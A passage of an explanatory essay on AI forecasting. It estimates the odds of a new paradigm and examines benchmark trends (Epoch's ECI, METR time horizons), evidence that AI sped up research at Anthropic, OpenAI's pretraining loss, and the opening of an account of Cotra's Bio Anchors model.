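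Alexander gives no figures for how fast the difficulty or the effective effort is growing, and they offset each other only if they grow at similar rates. More researchers also won't produce a new paradigm if they work on the current one. Alexander himself argues later in the post that leading laboratories will not risk new paradigms while larger language models keep getting better. If he is right, the hazard rate is low now and would jump when scaling stalls. The date of the next shift would then depend mostly on when that happens, and the age of the transformer would be a poor guide. One reader pointed out, however, that smaller laboratories can't afford to compete on scale and so already have a reason to try something else.

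### The case that AI needs a new paradigm

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, both think large language models will not lead to AGI. LeCun argues that a system trained to predict text does not acquire the model of the physical world it needs to plan. He favours networks that learn from video and other sensory data to predict how a situation will develop, without predicting every detail. Marcus argues that deep networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data, and wants to combine them with explicit symbols and rules.

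According to Alexander, LeCun expects the first AGI to come from within deep learning, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. The nine-year estimate therefore applies to LeCun's proposal, which calls for a new architecture and new training methods. Marcus's proposal is closer to a change of the whole approach, for which the estimate is sixteen years.

Some of Alexander's readers also debated whether AI models could learn continually. Developers freeze a model's parameters before release, so it can use what appears in a conversation but, unlike a person, does not learn from it permanently. One reader, citing the researcher Steven Byrnes, argued that a system trained mainly to imitate text cannot become one that learns continually. Another replied that developers already train models in ways other than imitation, and that the remaining obstacle is probably cost.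 They disagreed partly about what level of change is needed, since a new training method might be enough.

Even if LeCun or Marcus is right, Alexander's 25% is too high for the event they have in mind. It is the chance of any shift as large as the transformer, and such a shift might not supply what current models lack. Someone who gives it even odds of doing so would halve the figure to about 12%. Developers would also need time to build on the discovery. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, though Alexander attributes most of that delay to increases in scale that laboratories would not have to repeat.

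For other forecasts, any large shift matters, because it may break the trend on which they rest. The two formulas give the chance of one within a given forecast horizon:

| Size of shift | Method | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture or larger | Lindy's law, 9 years elapsed | 18% | 36% | 77% |
| Architecture or larger | Constant rate, 4 shifts since 1950 | 12% | 27% | 81% |
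| Whole approach | Lindy's law, 16 years elapsed | 11% | 24% | 65% |
| Whole approach | Constant rate, 3 shifts since 1950 | 10% | 22% | 74% |

Forecasters can reasonably assume that today's architecture will last in the near term, but over thirty years they probably have to allow for an entirely different approach. The table leaves out changes in training method. Alexander lists two of these since 2022, so forecasters may have to allow for one even over two years.

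## The 2024 move to reasoning models and the rate of progress

The move to reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, was only a change of training method. Two broad measures of AI progress cover the years before and after it, so they can show whether such a narrow change can break a trend that forecasters are extending. On both, models appear to have begun improving faster in 2024, though how much faster and why are less certain.

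### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can track progress only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero, strong models all score near 100%, and models reach that ceiling on most benchmarks within years or even months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) therefore joins many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks. Google DeepMind funded the paper, but Epoch owns the index.

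The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, which asks models to write programs for unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is 0.08 and the same improvement takes about 35 points. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the models' scores, without using release dates or computing power.

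The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch says that, in theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, so a steeper line means faster progress. A model's score can change when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested that model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in one published version and 153.1 in a later one, so a forecast about the ECI should name the version that will settle it.

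The index has the same gaps as its benchmarks, which rarely reproduce the complexity of real work. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, or publish only its best results. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which counters the selective reporting but does not stop the tuning. A single number also undervalues a model that is excellent in one field and poor elsewhere.

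### The METR time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

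A model's time horizon does not measure how long it can work unattended, and models usually finish tasks much faster than people. Nor does it mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every task of that length. When GPT-5 had a METR time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

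METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge built up over months. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours, and warns that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean a model can replace an experienced professional for a day.

Long tasks are also scarce. The version that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and people had been timed on just five of those. METR now describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months might be a statistical artefact.

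Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, finds deeper faults. The original version had only about three successful human timings per task, mostly from people in METR staff's professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it added bonuses for speed. About a third of the tasks in the largest set had public solutions, which models may have memorised. On the half of the tasks most like real work, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

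These faults affect the level of the METR time horizon more clearly than its growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's time horizon would also be doubled, but the growth rate would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with task length, for example because hourly pay caused longer delays on long tasks, or if newer models had memorised more solutions than older ones.

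### The break in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record, then compared how well their scores fit one straight line and two lines joined at a break, trying 5,000 dates for the break. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

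Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch used measures of fit that penalise the extra parameters. On the stricter of these, the Bayesian information criterion, the model with a break scored 47.0 and the single line 50.4 (lower is better). The difference corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of a break, or a probability of about 85% if the two models were considered equally likely beforehand. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, the same criterion favoured the break in about 80% of the samples.

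The size and date of the break are less certain. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. Only six of the 17 record-setting models came out before the break, and Epoch advises caution about scores from before 2023. A similar analysis of the METR time horizon found a 40% acceleration in October 2024.

METR's own figures also show shorter doubling times in more recent data. The METR time horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

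### Eight curves compared

A comparison of one line with two cannot distinguish a sudden break from a smooth acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested more possibilities on four measures. These were the ECI, the logarithm of the METR time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. The team fitted eight curves to each:

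| Curve | Formula | Pattern of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | A separate line for each type of model | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Line with optional break | One line or two, whichever fits better after a penalty | Constant pace, or one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by a fixed amount each year |
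| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration set by p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth without limit by a finite date |

The study uses the logarithm of the METR time horizon, so a straight line means that task length doubles at regular intervals. An exponential curve on that scale would mean that the doublings come faster and faster.

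The team judged the curves using expanding-window cross-validation, which tests how well each curve predicts scores it was not fitted to. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. The team fitted each curve to the data up to then and used it to predict the later scores. They then added the next observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. They measured accuracy by the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and result.

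The team calculated errors for the next observation alone and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. In advance, it chose six months as the main forecast horizon because that was long enough to be a real test of forecasting but short enough for the limited run of data. The study therefore tests only near-term forecasts.

More frequent releases can look like faster progress, so the team also prepared the data in four ways, including one that filled in the days between releases. They removed one observation at a time, or a tenth of the daily data, and checked whether the best-fitting curve changed.

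Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions on the ECI, the METR time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the precise growth rate remains uncertain. On WeirdML, a single line predicted best and there was no sign of acceleration.

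The split's success does not show that anyone could have used it to forecast the change. In June 2024 there were no public reasoning models to fit a second line to. Cross-validation keeps later scores out of the fitting, but the researchers chose the curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had mattered.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

In an update with data accessed in September 2026, Epoch AI fits one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to 10 non-reasoning ones. The reasoning line rises 14 ECI points a year, and the non-reasoning line rises 6. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line is already about 5 points above the other.

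The jump could explain why the first analysis estimated a break in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. Even the end of the estimate's 90% interval, 19 August, falls before that model's release. The analysis required its two lines to meet, so it could not represent a jump. Extended backwards, the reasoning line from the September update meets the non-reasoning line in early February 2024. Forcing the lines to meet could therefore put the break months too early even if reasoning models caused all of it.

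The April 2026 study avoids this problem by sorting models by type instead of date, but it says that "reasoning" is an imperfect label. Over the same few months, developers spent more computing power on answering questions and used more reinforcement learning after initial training. Some models that did not reason at length may have benefited from the extra reinforcement learning.

Progress in non-reasoning models had sped up before September 2024. The best score among them rose only 0.3 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. The slope of 6 points a year averages these two periods.

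The flat year is due in large part to GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead of other models of its time. It led the index for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, while the median stay at the top since then has been about seven weeks. A line through the nine non-reasoning models other than GPT-4 rises by 10.8 points a year. Compared with that line, reasoning models improve only about 1.3 times as fast, though they still start with a jump of about 5 points.

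The jump is thus better established than the change in slope. At 14 points a year, a 5-point jump brings later milestones forward by about four months, however distant they are. If the slope also steepened, forecasts that assume the old slope will have errors that grow with the forecast horizon.

Separate evidence suggests that later stages of training drove progress in this period, at least at OpenAI. By the company's own measurements, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 predict text about equally well after their initial training. The blogger thezvi infers in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training and the shift to reasoning, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how its models divide text into units.

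### Gains on tasks that are easy to check

The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check answers. Reinforcement learning works well on such tasks because the training program can reward correct answers. Epoch accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

WeirdML does not settle the matter, because it also tests programming with measurable results. Epoch suggests that it differs because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent training has not focused on these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

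Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but these can't show whether those fields accelerated more than others, because Epoch rescales each index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one (*Domain-specific ECI*).

METR's latest tests offer some direct evidence on work that needs judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical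 arguments.

These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not that they are improving at it more slowly. Measuring the pace would require giving the same open-ended tasks to models from before and after September 2024.

Results from inside companies also suggest that test scores overstate practical ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from METR and ECI data greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research.

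### Could both measures share an artefact?

The ECI and the METR time horizon may agree partly because they have the same flaw. Each joins easier tests to harder ones, and models reached the harder tests at about the time reasoning models appeared. If a given improvement raises scores more on those harder tests, steady progress will look like acceleration.

METR's original suite contained 66 single-step tasks that took people no more than 30 seconds, while longer tasks often required many steps in a row. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 98% to 99%, its score on single-step tasks barely changes, but its chance of completing 50 steps without an error rises from 36% to 61%.

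The choice of tasks affects METR's trend. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, which makes growth about a quarter faster. This increase is more than half the 40% acceleration that Epoch found in October 2024. The set of models also changed a little, but METR attributes the difference mainly to the tasks.

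The ECI has a similar weakness. Many newer benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the mix of tests may have shifted towards the strengths of the newest models. Epoch's formula fits a separate difficulty and slope for each benchmark but uses the same form of S-shaped curve for all of them. If some benchmarks do not follow that curve, the index can rank models correctly but misstate the distances between them, on which any claim of acceleration depends.

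When Epoch launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the METR time horizon. At that rate, ECI growth of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the two measures cover many of the same models and similar kinds of task, so they could easily share an error.

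Epoch's mathematics index addresses part of the objection because it estimates each question's difficulty and slope separately, but most of its questions come from tests introduced in 2024 or later. Progress did not accelerate on WeirdML, a single benchmark with no switch to a harder one. This is consistent with the acceleration elsewhere being an artefact, but also with Epoch's explanation about limited attempts and tools. A fixed test outside programming and mathematics, with a range wide enough to cover models from both periods, would help distinguish the two explanations.

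The distinction hardly matters for a question that will be resolved by an ECI score, because the forecaster has to predict that score, including any distortions in the scale. It matters a great deal to anyone who uses the score to predict scientific discoveries or the replacement of workers.

### Did progress resume at the old rate?

Scott Alexander argues that a new paradigm lets progress resume at the old rate. If so, forecasters could keep extending a trend through a change of method. Extending the trend line for non-reasoning models in Epoch's September 2026 ECI data to June 2026 gives a record of about 144 points, but the actual record, set by Claude Fable 5, was 162.5.

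About 5 points of that 19-point error came from the jump and almost all the rest from the steeper slope. Progress from September 2024 to June 2026 was about 2.7 times as fast as the line implied, which is the pace ratio. Leaving out GPT-4 gives a forecast of 151 and a pace ratio of about 1.6. Both forecasts are well below the actual result, even though their lines include models released as late as February 2025, which a forecaster in September 2024 could not have used.

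Alexander's claim has more support if the old rate includes the years before GPT-4. Between December 2021 and March 2023, the record rose from 104 points (DeepMind's Gopher) to 126 (GPT-4). That is about 17 points a year, faster than the pace since reasoning models arrived. On this view, the year after GPT-4 was the unusual period, and reasoning models helped to restore an earlier pace.

But that early rate is uncertain. Gopher's 90% interval runs from 82 to 110 points, and starting with GPT-3.5 in March 2022 instead of Gopher lowers the rate to about 7 points a year. We can't tell from these data whether progress returned to a long-run rate, but a recent trend did fail within two years of a change in training method, at least on this index.

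The same risk applies to the current line. Epoch projects a record of 170 points for 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The interval allows for errors in the scores and scatter around the line, but not for a bend in the line.

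## AI-assisted research and the acceleration measured in 2026

If each generation of models helps researchers build the next one sooner, advances will come closer together than they did in the past, and forecasters who extend the old trend will predict dates that are too late. Evidence from three companies in autumn 2026 was mixed. Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, OpenAI saw a sharp change in one stage of training, and Google DeepMind reported a steady pace.

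### METR's study of Anthropic

METR based its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on work its staff did at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

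METR measured Anthropic's progress with the AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval comes from one way of analysing the data, and METR's other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Based on the evidence as a whole, most of the METR staff on the project similarly judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their judgement covers only well-specified tasks.

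The estimate depends on the unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. Without them, it was about 1.7. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up with Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. Outsiders therefore learn of an acceleration late. METR (2026) had already warned in July that capability trends lag behind AI's effect on research, because the effect shows only once a finished model has the new abilities.

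### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic by October 2026, perhaps 80% of it. This is a share of the increase in the rate of progress, not of all progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI, Anthropic would then be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate, so AI would account for 38% of its current progress.

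The 80% figure is much less certain than the 1.9 figure because METR had to estimate what people and computing power would have achieved without AI. METR was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster, which would rule out one other explanation, but it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls on the company's chat system, their average estimate was that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

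Growth in code output can also overstate growth in research output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies a more than twofold rise in each researcher's effective output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In a simple model where research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives twice the research output. Others at METR disagreed with Kwa's conclusion. Doubling research effort also would not double the pace of progress if computing power limits it too.

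The interviews fit a moderate effect better than a twelvefold one. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely contributes entirely on its own, though there were signs that this would soon change.

### A verdict without most of the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that it had relied on removed material, but not what the material was. METR says the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Its independence offers some protection against a biased conclusion, but no outsider can repeat the analysis.

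The redactions also cover at least one competing explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) noticed that Anthropic had blacked out the name of a factor other than AI that one of its researchers favored as the explanation. Two of the eleven researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, but it also means that the evidence most useful to forecasters is the least likely to be published.

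Forecasts are also harder to resolve when the evidence is private. In August, Anthropic publicly stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. A forecast that AI would double the speed of Anthropic's research by August 2026 would have failed based on the public statement, but a grader with the private figures might have judged it too close to call.

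In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR disagreed with Anthropic and thought it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

According to thezvi, METR's team did not foresee a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. The range that METR considers unsurprising starts at 1.3 times, where Greenblatt's ends. His forecast therefore looks too low, though a grader would first have to establish that he and METR were estimating the same kind of speed-up.

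### Catching up, starting dates and spending

Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the apparent industry-wide acceleration of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, was an acceleration in OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models showed no acceleration that year. They accelerated by about as much in late 2025, when the slope of their trend roughly doubled. On this account, each company sped up once, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, and the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice.

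This explanation doesn't depend on AI agents, which were too weak in 2024 to be a plausible cause of OpenAI's acceleration. But it fits Anthropic's timeline poorly. Anthropic released its first model with extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the break that METR used. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic took a long time to go from adopting the method to using it at full scale, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

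METR's comparison with the rest of the industry gives some support to the idea that Anthropic was catching up. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, which removes more than half of the increase. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case the starting rate was too low and 1.9 overstates the acceleration. It also suggested that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor basis for judging Anthropic's.

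The starting date causes the same problem. METR lists unusually slow progress from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. After a slow period, a return to the normal pace looks like an acceleration, as it did in the industry-wide record after GPT-4's long lead.

Part of the change may have been a one-time jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested in spring 2026 that Anthropic might have put an unusually large amount of computing power into Mythos, which cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor. That would bring future progress forward without raising the pace afterwards. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the scores well. Several such redrawings fit about equally well, so the chart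 alone can't be used to determine how much of the change came from a jump and how much from a steeper slope.

More spending could also explain the acceleration, even though METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, because companies also spend on researchers and the AI agents they use. According to dprkay, AI spending by an OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August 2026, to $7,500 a day at list prices. Such growth can last only a few more doublings. Both spending and AI could be behind the acceleration, since agents may speed up research only while a company devotes ever more computing power to running them.

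These explanations lead to different forecasts. Progress should fall back towards the industry's pace if Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, and hold steady at the new pace if Anthropic had adopted an existing training method late. If a surge in spending on agents caused the acceleration, progress should slow when budgets stop growing. Progress should keep accelerating only if better models keep speeding up the research behind their successors. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in its current view.

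### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki disclosed how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. The measure is the loss, or log-perplexity:

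loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A token is a word or part of a word. The loss formula is the logarithmic score used to grade forecasters with its sign reversed, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026 about 0.76. These losses correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

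*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two joined lines to OpenAI's 13 models for METR. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. One would expect the opposite from standard scaling laws, which imply that each doubling of computing power reduces loss by less than the one before.

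The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the slow period before it. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, nearly as much as the first fitted line falls in four years. OpenAI's loss then barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. If GPT-3.5 dates from March 2022, a year before GPT-4, loss was falling by about 0.08 a year at the start of the record, and the 2026 pace is only about twice that. That earlier rate is uncertain because it comes from only two models.

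A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), proposes in *gw's Shortform* that the plateau and the drop have the same cause. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model that appeared around March 2026. OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, although it adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

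If delayed work arrived all at once, the average decline in loss over the whole record is a better guide to the future than the 2026 slope. That average is between 0.04 and 0.05 a year, based on METR's two lines. Pachocki expects new "transformative" abilities once loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, loss would reach that range in five to six months at the 2026 pace, but in about 16 to 21 months at 0.045 a year.

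### Could the drop in loss be an artefact?

According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI's sample of held-out text is small.

A change in training data could produce a steady fall in loss across several models. A small sample would not do so by itself, because all the models are tested on the same code. OpenAI concedes that loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. By the same logic, a model trained on more code, or on code more like OpenAI's, could score better on this test without being better at much else.

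Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have distorted the plateau. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so switching to them raises the loss of an equally good model. It is unclear whether the published figures are adjusted for this. If they are not, the change could have hidden some progress before 2026, but it would not explain the later drop.

Microsoft ran its own MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that a quirk of OpenAI's training data explains Sol's result. The check is only partial, because it does not cover the further fall to 0.76 and Microsoft had access to the test set.

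Loss also leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a loss curve for Anthropic in December and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. A sevenfold change in the slope of loss therefore does not mean the pace of AI changed sevenfold, and it cannot be compared with the figure of 1.9 at Anthropic.

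### Google DeepMind's steady pace

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. AI may still have contributed a great deal if progress would otherwise have slowed as the remaining problems became harder.

Records of how Google and OpenAI use AI internally also suggest slower change than benchmarks do. According to Naam, real work at both companies is far messier than test tasks, and models can handle only much shorter pieces of it. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the METR time horizon implied. This matters for estimating how useful the models are in research and how much they could be speeding it up.

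### A faster trend is not a faster run of paradigm shifts

All these measurements track the speed of improvement on a scale and do not count changes of method. A company can improve twice as fast on an index by running more experiments on the same kind of network, and it can also adopt a new method that only keeps it on the old trend. OpenAI's loss record is a clear example, since the change of training method in 2024 barely affected it.

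There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's progress along the trend sped up, likely to between 1.4 and 2 times its old rate. AI is probably the main cause, but this has not been proven. OpenAI's pretraining also sped up, though OpenAI says this was mostly for reasons other than AI. Google DeepMind's overall pace did not change noticeably.

The same evidence provides almost no information about how often paradigm shifts occur. Neither METR's published findings nor OpenAI's explanation of its loss curve identifies a new architecture or a new overall approach. The factor that Anthropic redacted could be a new training method, but it could as easily involve organisation or data.

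In OpenAI's forecast about new methods, Pachocki argues that deep learning research, like mathematics, has a history of simple insights that people missed for years, and that an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Pachocki acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect because deep learning relies more on experiments. A model can check a proof without training anything, but testing a new architecture requires costly training runs. The forecast can't be given a Brier score because "conceivably" doesn't state a probability.

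Forecasters can still ask what would follow if the acceleration did extend to paradigm shifts. Suppose the next shift depends on the amount of research done instead of the number of years that pass. Two years at 1.9 times the old speed then count as 3.8 years in the waiting-time rule. For a shift the size of the transformer, with nine years elapsed, the chances become:

| Speed of research | Shift within 2 years | Shift within 5 years |
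|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 18% | 36% |
| 1.4 times | 24% | 44% |
| 1.9 times | 30% | 51% |

The adjustment is substantial but smaller than the word "doubling" suggests, and it is probably still too large. METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, which don't include the search for a new architecture. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Faster progress with existing methods also gives laboratories less reason to look for new ones. If Scott Alexander is right that companies avoid new paradigms while the current one keeps producing gains, the acceleration of 2026 could even postpone the next paradigm shift.

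## Bio Anchors, a thirty-year forecast made in 2020

If the current paradigm lasts, a forecaster can extend its trends for decades. Ajeya Cotra did this in a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, writing most of it between mid-2019 and mid-2020. The report became known as Bio Anchors because it uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power training an advanced AI system would take. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that she had concentrated on the structure and that the numbers were still "very much in flux". Her headline median forecast was the early 2050s, about thirty years away.

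The forecast concerns transformative AI, which Cotra defined in a 2021 podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, as AI that would make the economy grow ten times as fast. However, the model estimates a capability milestone, the date when someone could afford to train such a system. Any effect on growth would come later.

### From brains to a date

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used six comparisons. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The highest is the computation in the nervous systems of all animals over the evolutionary history that produced humans. Another bases the size of the network on the amount of information in the human genome.

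The remaining three estimate how much training a neural network would need if it did roughly as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether it acted well, from seconds to years. Cotra calls this the "effective horizon length", which is unrelated to a forecast horizon. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability over the six comparisons and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low, but none for the possibility that all were far too high.

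Cotra then estimates the supply, which is how much computation the largest project can afford. Supply grows because computation gets cheaper, the economy grows, and AI takes a larger share of investment, as Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains. Cotra generally assumed that better algorithms would also halve the computation needed about every two and a half years, up to a limit. The forecast date is when supply meets need. Because the estimated need is a range, the model gives a probability for every year.

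If growth were constant, the calculation would fit on one line:

years to wait = log(need / supply) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Effective compute is the amount of physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

### A version with round numbers

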